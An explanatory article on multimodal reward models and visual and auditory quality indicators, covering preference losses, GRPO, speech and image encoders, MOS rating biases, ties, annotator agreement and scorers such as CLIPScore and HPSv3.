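# Visual and auditory quality indicators in multimodal reward models

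## What reward models and quality indicators are

A reward model scores an AI system's output, or picks the better of two outputs, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers need a stand-in because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a helpful answer or a pleasing picture. Most people can, however, say which of two they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons. It can then score outputs that no person has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with such scores, calls reward models proxy objectives, meaning that developers optimise the score in place of what they actually want. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses the term more broadly to include fixed rules and software tools that produce a reward.

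Researchers developed much of the method for text. A multimodal reward model covers more than one modality, or kind of input or output, such as text, images, video, speech or other sound. An omni-modal model covers text, vision and audio together. Adding modalities also adds ways for an output to fail. An image can match its caption and still be blurred, and a synthetic voice can pronounce every word correctly but in a monotone. A quality indicator is a measured property of an output, such as sharpness, word errors or the offset between lips and voice, that can be used to compute a reward. Some systems build their whole reward from a few indicators, while others learn a single score from human comparisons without computing any named indicator.

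### Learning a score from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same request, with a label saying which one people prefer. Developers usually turn pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as exp(r), where the score r may be any number, the formula becomes

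P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a reward model gives picture A a score of 1.2 and picture B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model puts the chance that people prefer A at 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and nobody can compare it with a 1.2 from a different reward model.

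Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if people preferred A and 1.17 if they preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss for images and computes the score from both the image and the text prompt. The basic loss does not account for how strongly people preferred the winner. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin for strong preferences, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

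The usual test of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it favours the output people preferred. Guessing gives 50% when ties are excluded. Su and colleagues tested five widely used scorers on ImageRewardDB, a collection of human preferences between generated images, and got between 57.1% and 66.8% on its test pairs. These low scores are less surprising given that people also disagree about such pairs; the same paper cites agreement between annotators as low as 73% in other preference data. Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart a model scores the two outputs, which matters a lot once the scores are used for training.

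### Choosing among outputs and training on them

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which generates N outputs for one request, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the generator. Su and colleagues tried this with N = 50 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours, positions and counts. With SD-Turbo, a fast image generator, selection by their reward model reached 64.5% accuracy, against 62.4% for the next-best scorer. With the stronger FLUX.1-Schnell, it reached 78.1%, against 75.7%. Best-of-N requires N generations for every request, and its output can't be better than the best candidate in the batch.

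The other use is to change the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. One common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics problems. The generator produces a group of outputs for one request (64 in that paper), the reward model scores each, and each output gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

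Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If four recordings of one sentence receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

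Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give exactly the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards that are much further apart. A difference that may be only noise in an indicator can therefore affect the generator as much as a real one. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division, with the drawback that requests on which only one or two outputs succeed would then count for less. Those requests may be the ones most worth learning from.

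The opposite problem occurs when every output in the group earns the same reward. All the advantages are then zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal fades. For example, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) computed a reward from the character errors in a speech recogniser's transcripts of synthetic speech, but in most cases this reward was already at its maximum. The researchers added a second reward, the probability that the recogniser assigned to the intended text, because it still varied when the error count did not.

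### From pixels and waveforms to vectors

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. An encoder is a network that turns pixels or a waveform into vectors of the same kind.

*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a typical way to feed images to a language model. The system cuts the image into small patches, and a single linear map turns each patch into a vector. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then revises each vector using the others. A merger joins neighbouring vectors, and a projector converts the result to the length the language model requires. The encoder in *OmniGround* (2026) uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges them in blocks of two by two, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels starts as 1,024 patches and reaches the language model as 256 vectors. For video, the same encoder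 also groups consecutive frames in pairs, which halves the number of vectors.

*HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second, then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has over time in each of 128 frequency bands. The bands are spaced roughly to match how people hear pitch. Each column of the chart covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses these columns to 25 vectors a second, and a small two-layer network converts them into inputs for the language model. Ten seconds of speech therefore goes from 160,000 measurements to about 1,000 columns, then to 250 vectors.

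This compression matters because a reward model cannot penalise a defect that its encoder has discarded. A recording at 16,000 measurements a second holds no frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so the model cannot detect hiss or missing brightness above that limit. The *HyperCLOVA* encoder was also originally part of Whisper, a speech recogniser. Training for transcription rewards a network for preserving the words, but presumably does less to preserve the texture of the voice.

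A scalar reward model, which some papers call discriminative, turns the vectors into a single number. In Lambert's account of the standard design, the language model reads the request and the output, and a small linear layer converts the model's final internal vector into the score. A lighter design omits the language model and applies the scoring layer directly to the encoder's vectors. A generative reward model instead writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train one that reasons about two candidates and then names the winner. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) separately distinguishes pointwise models, which score one output at a time, from pairwise models, which rank several against each other.

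### Judging a text about a picture, and judging the picture

The term "multimodal reward model" covers two kinds of task that the literature often does not distinguish. In an understanding task, the question includes an image, video or recording, and the reward model judges a text answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph with the query "What is the attire of the kayaker?", to which a model might answer "Yellow". In a generation task, the request is a text such as "Generate an image of a cat", and the reward model judges the resulting picture.

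Preference pairs for understanding differ from those for generation. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a test set for understanding, builds each pair from one video, one question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. *VA-Judger* (2026), which is for generation, scores jointly generated video and audio on the quality of each, their fit to the text, and their consistency with each other. *Omni-Reward* (2025) covers both as separate task types. The outputs in its understanding tasks are text about an image, a video or an audio recording, while those in most of its generation tasks are images, video or audio made from text. Its image-editing task has an image as both input and output.

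The difference matters for quality indicators because the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. In an understanding pair, both answers concern the same photograph, so any part of the score that depends only on the photograph, for instance on its sharpness, cancels out. Su and colleagues work through this cancellation for pairs that share one image and differ in the caption. In a generation pair, the two pictures differ, so the effects of sharpness, artefacts and style do not cancel and can decide the result, even when the duller picture follows the prompt more faithfully.

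A reward model's accuracy at judging understanding is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy at judging generation, and vice versa. Some models do both, and Wang and colleagues report separate results for each. Their training method raised accuracy from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, which tests understanding, and from 70.2% to 75.7% on GenAI-Bench, which tests generation. Visual and auditory quality indicators apply mainly to generation, but they also apply to understanding tasks when the answer is spoken, because the reply then has a sound as well as content.

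### Four kinds of quality indicator

There are many quality indicators. For speech, audio and music alone, the *VERSA* software toolkit (Shi, Shim and colleagues, 2024) offers 65 metrics in 729 variations. Quality indicators sort fairly well into four kinds, based on what each compares the output with.

Signal measurements apply a fixed formula to the pixels or the waveform. Sharpness is an example for images. For speech, *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025) lists PESQ, which estimates perceived quality, and STOI, which estimates intelligibility. Signal measurements take little compute and always give the same score for the same input. Their drawback as rewards is that many need a reference. *TTSDS2* (2025), a comparison of metrics for synthetic speech, says that PESQ and STOI require a matching recording of the utterance. That recording is available when testing audio compression,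 but not when a model generates a new sentence.

Learned predictors of human ratings can score a recording or picture without a reference to compare it with. Researchers collect recordings or pictures with their mean opinion scores (the average of people's ratings, usually from 1 to 5) and train a network to predict those scores. UTMOS, NISQA and DNSMOS do this for speech. Such a predictor is close to a reward model, but it can measure only what its training ratings cover.

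Cross-modal match scores measure how well two modalities fit each other. CLIP, for example, has one encoder that turns text into a vector and another that does the same for images. Developers use the similarity of the two vectors to score how well a picture matches its caption. VQAScore instead uses the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its answers about the picture. Measures of the timing between lip movements and voice are also cross-modal match scores.

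The last kind runs another model on the output and checks the result. The standard example is to run a speech recogniser on synthetic speech and count the errors in the transcript. Speaker similarity is measured similarly, using a network trained to tell voices apart. The network converts two recordings into vectors, and the indicator is how similar the vectors are. *TTSDS2* notes that this needs a reference recording, though not one of the same words.

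The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and other authors draw them differently. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) divides audio metrics by technique into rule-based, embedding-based and learning-based. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* counts Fréchet audio distance as a signal-level metric, although it is usually calculated from neural network features. The metric compares collections of recordings, so it can help compare two finished systems but cannot supply a reward for a single output.

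### Why a transcript is not enough

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant for the capital of Australia and it produces two spoken replies, both consisting of the word "Canberra". One is clear, while the other crackles and wobbles in pitch, which makes it hard to understand. A recogniser may well return "Canberra" for both, since engineers build recognisers to recover words from bad recordings. A reward model that receives only the transcript then gives both replies the same score, so the Bradley-Terry probability is 0.5. If every reply in a GRPO group has that transcript, every advantage is zero, and training does not favour the clear reply over the garbled one. Severe enough garbling would eventually corrupt the transcript, but most listeners would stop listening well before that point.

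Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) show this effect in Korean call-centre speech. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, they trained a speech generator with GRPO on a reward that combined a speech recogniser's character errors with a likelihood term. Character errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system they tested, but listeners ranked the result last in blind comparisons. Its Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, was 754, against 1,150 for the same generator before this training. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, and a gap of 396 points on the usual version of that scale means that listeners would choose the earlier voice about nine times in ten. The pitch had flattened towards a monotone, which a transcript does not record. The test was small, with 596 votes from 27 people spread over nine systems, so the direction of the result is more reliable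 than the exact ratings.

The earlier text-to-speech study with a similar pair of rewards reported more natural pauses in its output, which seems to suggest the opposite. That observation is based on example utterances, whereas Shin and colleagues asked listeners to compare pitch and flow directly. I would give the listeners' judgments more weight. When the Korean team instead trained the original generator on human preference pairs, 200 in each round, its rating was 1,190 after the second round and its character error rate was 3.60%.

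## How human ratings become training labels

Shin and colleagues used choices between two recordings to improve their Korean voice. Speech researchers have more often asked listeners to rate one clip at a time and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). A training loss can use either choices or ratings, but ratings need more care because the same number can mean different things in different tests.

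### Why a 3.8 in one test is not a 3.8 in another

A mean opinion score (MOS) depends on the listeners, the instructions and the other clips in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) reviews earlier evidence on all three. In a reanalysis of a 2013 speech synthesis contest, the ranking of the systems changed with the number of listeners, and the statistical significance results became stable only with 30 listeners. Scores also shift with the wording of the question, and the same sentence can score differently when heard alone than when heard within a paragraph.

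Cooper and Yamagishi's own experiment tested how a clip's rating depends on the other clips in the test. They started from BVCC, a set of listener ratings, collected in one large test, of speech from 187 sources, mostly synthesis and voice conversion systems. They kept the better half of the systems, then the better half of those, and so on down to 11, running a new listening test at each of the four stages. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, but new listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s. The worst of the 11 lost 1.28 points, and in each of the other three tests some system lost about a point.

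This is range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale however good or bad the clips are. Some of the drop may come from using different listeners, but the systems that fell most were near the bottom of their new tests, as the bias predicts. Listeners still gave more high scores than low ones, so they did not spread their ratings evenly over the scale. A narrow range can also help distinguish similar systems. The original test found only two statistically significant differences among the top 11 systems, while the narrowest test found 25.

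The bias may have lowered the published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser. Its MOS was 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Those tests differed in many ways, but stronger competitors probably account for part of the decline. Giving listeners fixed reference clips only partly helps. *ODAQ* (2024), a set of listening tests that used a hidden reference and a scale from 0 to 100, found that listeners avoided both ends of the scale and that mean scores differed between its two laboratories. A model trained to predict ratings pooled from several tests may therefore learn to give different scores to equally good clips.

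### Choosing instead of rating

Raters can choose between two clips or pictures without sharing a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit by having 15 experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects and also compare them in pairs. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparing required 45,900 judgments, against 3,750 for rating, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

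Comparisons do not show whether the better of two paintings is any good. To set a fixed scale, Zhao and colleagues used the ratings on which the experts agreed best. Best-of-N and GRPO don't need a fixed scale because they only compare outputs for the same request, but a developer who wants to reject every output below some standard does. Scores from comparisons also rest on the assumption, stated by Su and colleagues, that each image has a quality that does not depend on the image beside it.

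### Turning old ratings into pairs

Researchers already have a lot of mean opinion score (MOS) data, and *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use it without comparing ratings across tests. Its benchmark, MOS-RMBench, pairs clips within each of six collections of rated speech and singing. Some pairs share their words but differ in speaker or system, some share the speaker or system but differ in words, and the rest differ in both. The clip with the higher MOS is labeled as preferred, whatever the size of the gap. The benchmark has 55,333 pairs for training and 9,240 for testing. Of the test pairs, 3,000 come from VMC'23, a collection not used in training.

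Cao and colleagues then trained several kinds of reward model from the same audio language model, Qwen2-Audio. They trained the scalar models with either the Bradley-Terry loss or the mean squared error between the model's score and the clip's MOS. Their "semi-scalar" models first describe the clip's noise, distortion, continuity and naturalness, then give a score. The generative models take both clips as input and write a comparison. The team trained these first on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then by reinforcement learning with GRPO or a variant called DAPO. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

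| Model | Overall | VMC'23 | BVCC | TMHINT-QI | SOMOS | SingMOS | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 80.04 | 77.73 | 85.70 | 81.10 | 76.80 | 74.80 | 83.93 |
| Scalar, squared error | 75.83 | 72.23 | 82.80 | 79.40 | 74.30 | 69.80 | 79.33 |
| Semi-scalar, Bradley-Terry | 78.82 | 75.70 | 85.50 | 80.60 | 75.30 | 78.20 | 81.07 |
| Semi-scalar, squared error | 77.01 | 73.67 | 84.50 | 80.50 | 75.20 | 76.10 | 77.81 |
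| Generative, examples only | 74.63 | 69.23 | 80.60 | 77.90 | 70.00 | 75.10 | 79.60 |
| Generative, GRPO | 76.94 | 73.13 | 82.50 | 78.10 | 74.60 | 76.40 | 80.31 |
| Generative, DAPO | 77.60 | 73.13 | 82.60 | 79.30 | 74.40 | 77.50 | 82.05 |
| UTMOS | 68.18 | 60.83 | 86.70 | 68.10 | 65.00 | 63.80 | 73.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.26 | 65.57 | 63.90 | 73.20 | 64.10 | 58.50 | 81.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.23 | 58.43 | 54.00 | 69.90 | 56.30 | 57.70 | 63.97 |

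UTMOS, the older MOS predictor, has the best result on BVCC and close to the worst on VMC'23. Its developers built it for a 2022 challenge that used the BVCC ratings, so its BVCC result shows how well it learned that one test's listeners and clips. The two general-purpose models at the bottom date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

The most informative comparison is between the two scalar models, which scored 80.04% with the Bradley-Terry loss and 75.83% with squared error. The pairs are the same ratings with the sizes of the gaps removed, so they add no information, and the 4.2-point advantage must come from the loss. Cao and colleagues suggest that squared error is more sensitive to differences in scale between collections, and the larger advantage of 5.5 points on VMC'23 fits that explanation. The test also somewhat favours the Bradley-Terry loss, because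 pairwise accuracy measures the ordering that this loss trains, not how close predictions are to the MOS.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same professional annotators score individual videos from 1 to 5 and choose between pairs. On videos from recent generators, a model trained on the choices matched people's overall preferences 72.58% of the time, compared with 70.16% for one trained on the scores. The advantage was largest for motion quality, at 73.50% compared with 65.56%. On a test of older, shorter videos, the two models performed almost equally well. The choices may have been more informative labels because annotators could often pick the better of two videos they had given the same score.

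### How often a small gap gives the wrong order

Every model tested on MOS-RMBench did badly on pairs with similar ratings. Cao and colleagues sorted the pairs in each collection by MOS gap and split them into equal bins. In the bin with the smallest gaps, even the best scalar model ranked at least 40% of pairs wrongly, and errors fell steeply as the gap widened. They concluded that the models cannot detect fine differences, but noise in the labels could produce much the same pattern.

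Suppose that 10 people rate each clip and that their ratings of any one clip have a standard deviation of 1 point. That spread is realistic for a five-point scale. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe a street looked in a photograph, it averaged 1.006 points. The mean of 10 such ratings has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the difference between two means has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45. If all true gaps were equally likely before the test (a flat prior), then

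P(the clip with the higher MOS is truly better) = Φ(observed gap / 0.45)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An observed gap of 0.1 gives 59%, a gap of 0.5 gives 87%, and a gap of 1.5 gives more than 99.9%.

A model that always ranked pairs correctly would thus agree with the labels on only 59% of pairs with a gap of 0.1, and its error rate would appear to be 41%. A model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly would score about 55%, so accuracy on such pairs barely distinguishes the two models. The flat prior is also generous, because a small observed gap is even more likely to be luck if most of the systems in a test are about equally good. Adding listeners raises agreement slowly, and going from 59% to 95% would take about 540 ratings per clip.

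Noise probably does not explain all the errors. In the results that Cao and colleagues quote, the generative models reached 57% to 63% on pairs with gaps of up to 0.5. Under the assumptions above, a perfect judge would reach about 71% at a gap of 0.25, the middle of that range. This comparison is rough because the real collections have different numbers of ratings per clip (BVCC has eight).

Cao and colleagues tried to improve the generative models with a reward that takes the gap into account. They divided each pair's MOS gap by the 90th percentile of gaps in its collection and capped the result at 1. Calling this number d, they added the following to the usual reward for a correct verdict:

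if the verdict is right: 0.5 × (1 + cos(πd))

if the verdict is wrong: 0.5 × (−1 + cos(πd))

On a very close pair, a correct verdict adds an extra 1 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts nothing. On a pair with a wide gap, a correct verdict adds nothing extra and a wrong one subtracts 1. This seems sensible because it avoids penalizing a model for not matching a label that is close to random. Overall accuracy rose from 76.94% to 78.00% with GRPO and from 77.60% to 78.08% with DAPO. On close pairs in TMHINT-QI, a collection of noisy and cleaned-up Mandarin speech, accuracy rose from 57.44% to 60.74% with GRPO.

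The gap may not have caused these gains. For any one pair, the extra reward is exactly 1 higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one, whatever the value of d. GRPO takes several verdicts on the same pair and subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward, so the part that depends on the gap cancels out. The improvement may come from variation between training runs, or from a training detail that is missing from the published formula.

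### What to do with ties

People often can't choose between two outputs, and the Bradley-Terry model has no place for that answer. The standard loss simply discards ties, as *SoliReward* (2025) points out. Liu and colleagues instead used an extension of the model from 1967 with a third outcome:

P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

The formula for B swaps the two scores, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant θ sets how common ties are, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With θ = 5, the value Liu and colleagues chose, two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of a tie. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the ordinary model gives a 69% chance that the first video is preferred. With θ = 5, the chances are 31% for the first, 8% for the second and 61% for a tie.

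When trained without ties, the video model often gave clearly different scores to videos that people had judged equal. Training with ties moved those differences towards zero. Accuracy at sorting pairs into win, loss or tie on visual quality rose from 52.33% to 60.52%, while accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell from 77.10% to 76.31%. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes a different extension, by Davidson in 1970, which makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. *CropReward* (2026) uses Davidson's extension to score 15 versions of a photograph from people's judgments of all 105 pairs.

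A tie can also mean that each output is better in a different way. *EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, turns such a tie into two training examples with opposite winners. If the model gives each output a single score, the combined loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the effect is much like training on a tie. Recording which output is better in which way requires a separate label for each quality.

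### Labels for separate dimensions

Liu and colleagues collected separate judgments of visual quality, motion quality and fit to the text for 182,000 video pairs. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators judged each of 918,315 image pairs on four dimensions. VA-Judger has similar labels for each dimension of video with sound. Annotators for *Omni-Reward* write their own criteria.

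Speech researchers also rate separate dimensions of quality. The QualiSpeech collection has 12,450 recordings with ratings for noise, distortion, naturalness, listening effort, continuity, speed and overall quality. Kostenok, Salzmann and Cernak (2026) used it in *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* to train a model that describes a recording's faults, with a separate reward for each dimension. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an earlier method that rewarded the description as a whole.

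### How often people agree about images

Annotators' agreement varies widely with the images and with who is rating them. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of generated images. When two annotators each picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties included, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

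Professional designers agreed much less about posters, logos and other graphic design. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five designers compare pairs of designs from four image generators. The panels were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36%, and split three to two on 47%. Random votes would give 6%, 31% and 63%. These splits imply that any two designers on a panel agreed about 58% of the time. They agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly (61%) and least on colour harmony (55%).

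Zhu and colleagues put a single designer's accuracy at 74.1% and treat it as a ceiling for models. But their formula counts the designer's own vote toward the majority, so even random voters would score about 69%. If each designer is compared only with the other four, and an even split counts as half right, the vote splits give an accuracy of about 60%, where chance is 50%. A small model that the researchers trained on these labels reached 61.1%, roughly the level of one designer by this measure. The nine existing models they tested reached at most 54.3%.

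*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that annotators agreed less when the two images came from generators of similar quality. As generators improve and converge in quality, new preference labels may therefore become noisier, even if annotators are just as careful.

Developers can raise agreement by screening annotators and filtering pairs. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) admitted only annotators who matched a panel of artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, and collected 9 to 19 votes on each pair. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in an earlier version of the dataset. They trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the winner. *TIT-Score* (2025) names a winner when at least 8 of its 15 annotators express a preference and 75% of those prefer the same image. Strict rules give cleaner labels, but a model trained only on easy cases gets little evidence about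 pairs on which people disagree.

The label can instead record how the votes split. If three of five people prefer A, the target is 60%, and the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the label records only that A won, training keeps increasing the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on vote shares and gave more weight to pairs on which the panel agreed.

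### What averaging does to taste

A moderate number of random label errors seems fairly harmless. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts while training an image generator and found only a small loss of quality. Differences of taste are not random, though. A 60% vote for A could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60% of people love A and 40% can't stand it. The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same score difference in both cases. In the second case, if a generator learns to produce only images like A, 40% of people never get the images they prefer.

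Zhu and colleagues tested for such factions by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, while the designers' votes produced one on 6% to 15%. The researchers concluded that the designers share a weak common taste, with some individual noise. The low rate of cycles does not rule out two factions, because if three designers share one fixed ranking and two share another, the three win every vote and no cycle appears.

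Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of personal taste in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They collected 15 ratings for each of about 5,000 generated images and recorded who gave each rating. When two people disagree about which of two images is better, a model that gives each image a single score can match only one of them, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. A model that also received information about the person reached 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people.

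Maerten and colleagues also used this model to rewrite image prompts for six people. On an Elo scale fitted to 7,650 comparisons, the original images scored 1016, images tuned to someone else's taste 1038, and images tuned to the viewer's own taste 1065. More than half of the improvement came from matching the individual. Still, a gap of 27 points means that viewers would choose images tuned to their own taste over those tuned to someone else's only about 54% of the time. When the researchers tuned images to age groups instead, those for younger people were more saturated. An average score may therefore partly reflect the ages of the raters.

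## Measuring the quality of images and video

A score trained on people's choices also reflects their tastes. CLIP similarity avoids this problem by measuring only how well an image matches a text, and it needs no human ratings.

### CLIP similarity

CLIP's developers trained its image and text encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that a picture and its own caption produce similar vectors and mismatched pairs produce dissimilar ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into an indicator. If c is the text's vector and v is the picture's, then

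cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| × |v|)

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c · v multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, while |c| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4. The factor of 2.5 stretches these to a scale from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. The computation takes little compute, and in 2021 one consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 pairs a minute.

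CLIPScore is good at catching wrong nouns. Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore rated the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. CLIPScore is much worse at catching wrong relations between nouns. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP's text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

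Each item in the Winoground test has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A scorer passes an item if it picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. People pass 85.5% of items and random scores pass 16.7%, but CLIPScore passes only 7.8%. CLIPScore probably falls below chance because the two captions have nearly the same vector, so the image closer to one caption is usually closer to the other as well.

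CLIP similarity is a poor measure of visual quality. The version that Hessel and colleagues used divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches. If the original picture is 1,024 pixels square, each patch covers about 146 by 146 of its pixels, so a malformed finger may have little effect on the score.

### Scores trained on preferences

Three models from 2023 were made by further training encoders of this type on human choices between images. ImageReward is based on BLIP, a relative of CLIP that can combine image and text features before scoring, and its dataset has 137,000 pairs. PickScore and HPSv2 are based on CLIP. PickScore's dataset has 584,000 choices by users, and HPSv2's has 798,000 by annotators. All three take an image and its prompt and output one number, which mixes how well the image fits the prompt with how much people like it.

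In HPSv3, Ma and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that processes the image and prompt together. They also changed the output to a mean and a spread for each image's score. The predicted probability that people prefer image A to image B is sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score, averaged over both spreads. For means of 1.2 and 0.4, a standard deviation of 1 on each score lowers this probability from 69% to about 64%. During training, the model can therefore lower its confidence on a pair with a doubtful label without moving the two means closer together.

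The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, as Ma and colleagues report it, on the test sets of three preference collections.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic (PickScore's data) | HPDv2 (HPSv2's data) | HPDv3 (HPSv3's data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

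CLIP similarity does no better than guessing at predicting which image people will prefer on HPDv3, which includes real photographs and images from newer generators. When most images fit their prompts, the degree of fit no longer predicts their choice.

HPSv3 has its largest lead on its own dataset, HPDv3, but the training data alone do not explain that lead. A CLIP encoder that Ma and colleagues trained under the same conditions reached only 63.5% accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion version reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss. Predicting a spread for each score added 0.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the larger vision-language model.

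Preference scores such as HPSv2 are better at ranking generators than at ranking single images. HPSv2 picks the image people preferred in 65.3% of pairs from the HPDv3 dataset, but its ranking of 11 generators correlates with people's ranking at 0.87, and HPSv3's at 0.94. Averaging over thousands of images removes most of the error in a generator's score. A reward has to score each image separately, so pairwise accuracy is more relevant to training.

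Scorers trained on preferences still judge relations poorly. On Winoground, Lin and colleagues found that ImageReward passed 12.8% of items, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%, all below chance. HPSv3 has a stronger language model, but *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) lists it among the scorers that often misjudge complex spatial relations between several objects. A single score also doesn't show whether an image lost on beauty or on accuracy. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) reuses the HPSv3 recipe with a newer model, Qwen3.5, but trains separate scores for appearance and text match, for both images and video.

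### Detecting the requested objects

A more literal approach is to check whether the requested objects are in the image. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes an image and the names of objects, and draws a box around each one it finds. *IRIS* (2025) describes a reward computed from these boxes. Each requested object scores 1 if the detector finds it and 0 otherwise. If the prompt specifies how many objects there should be, the reward depends on the number detected. For a prompt such as "a cup to the left of a book", the reward uses the positions of the two boxes and their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

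An object detector's result is easy to interpret, but a red cup and a blue cup earn the same reward. *T2I-R1* (2025), which compares several rewards for training an image generator, found that the detector helped least with attributes such as colour and texture. The small improvement there came from more of the requested objects appearing. A human preference score did well on attributes and poorly on relations, so the two rewards can partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

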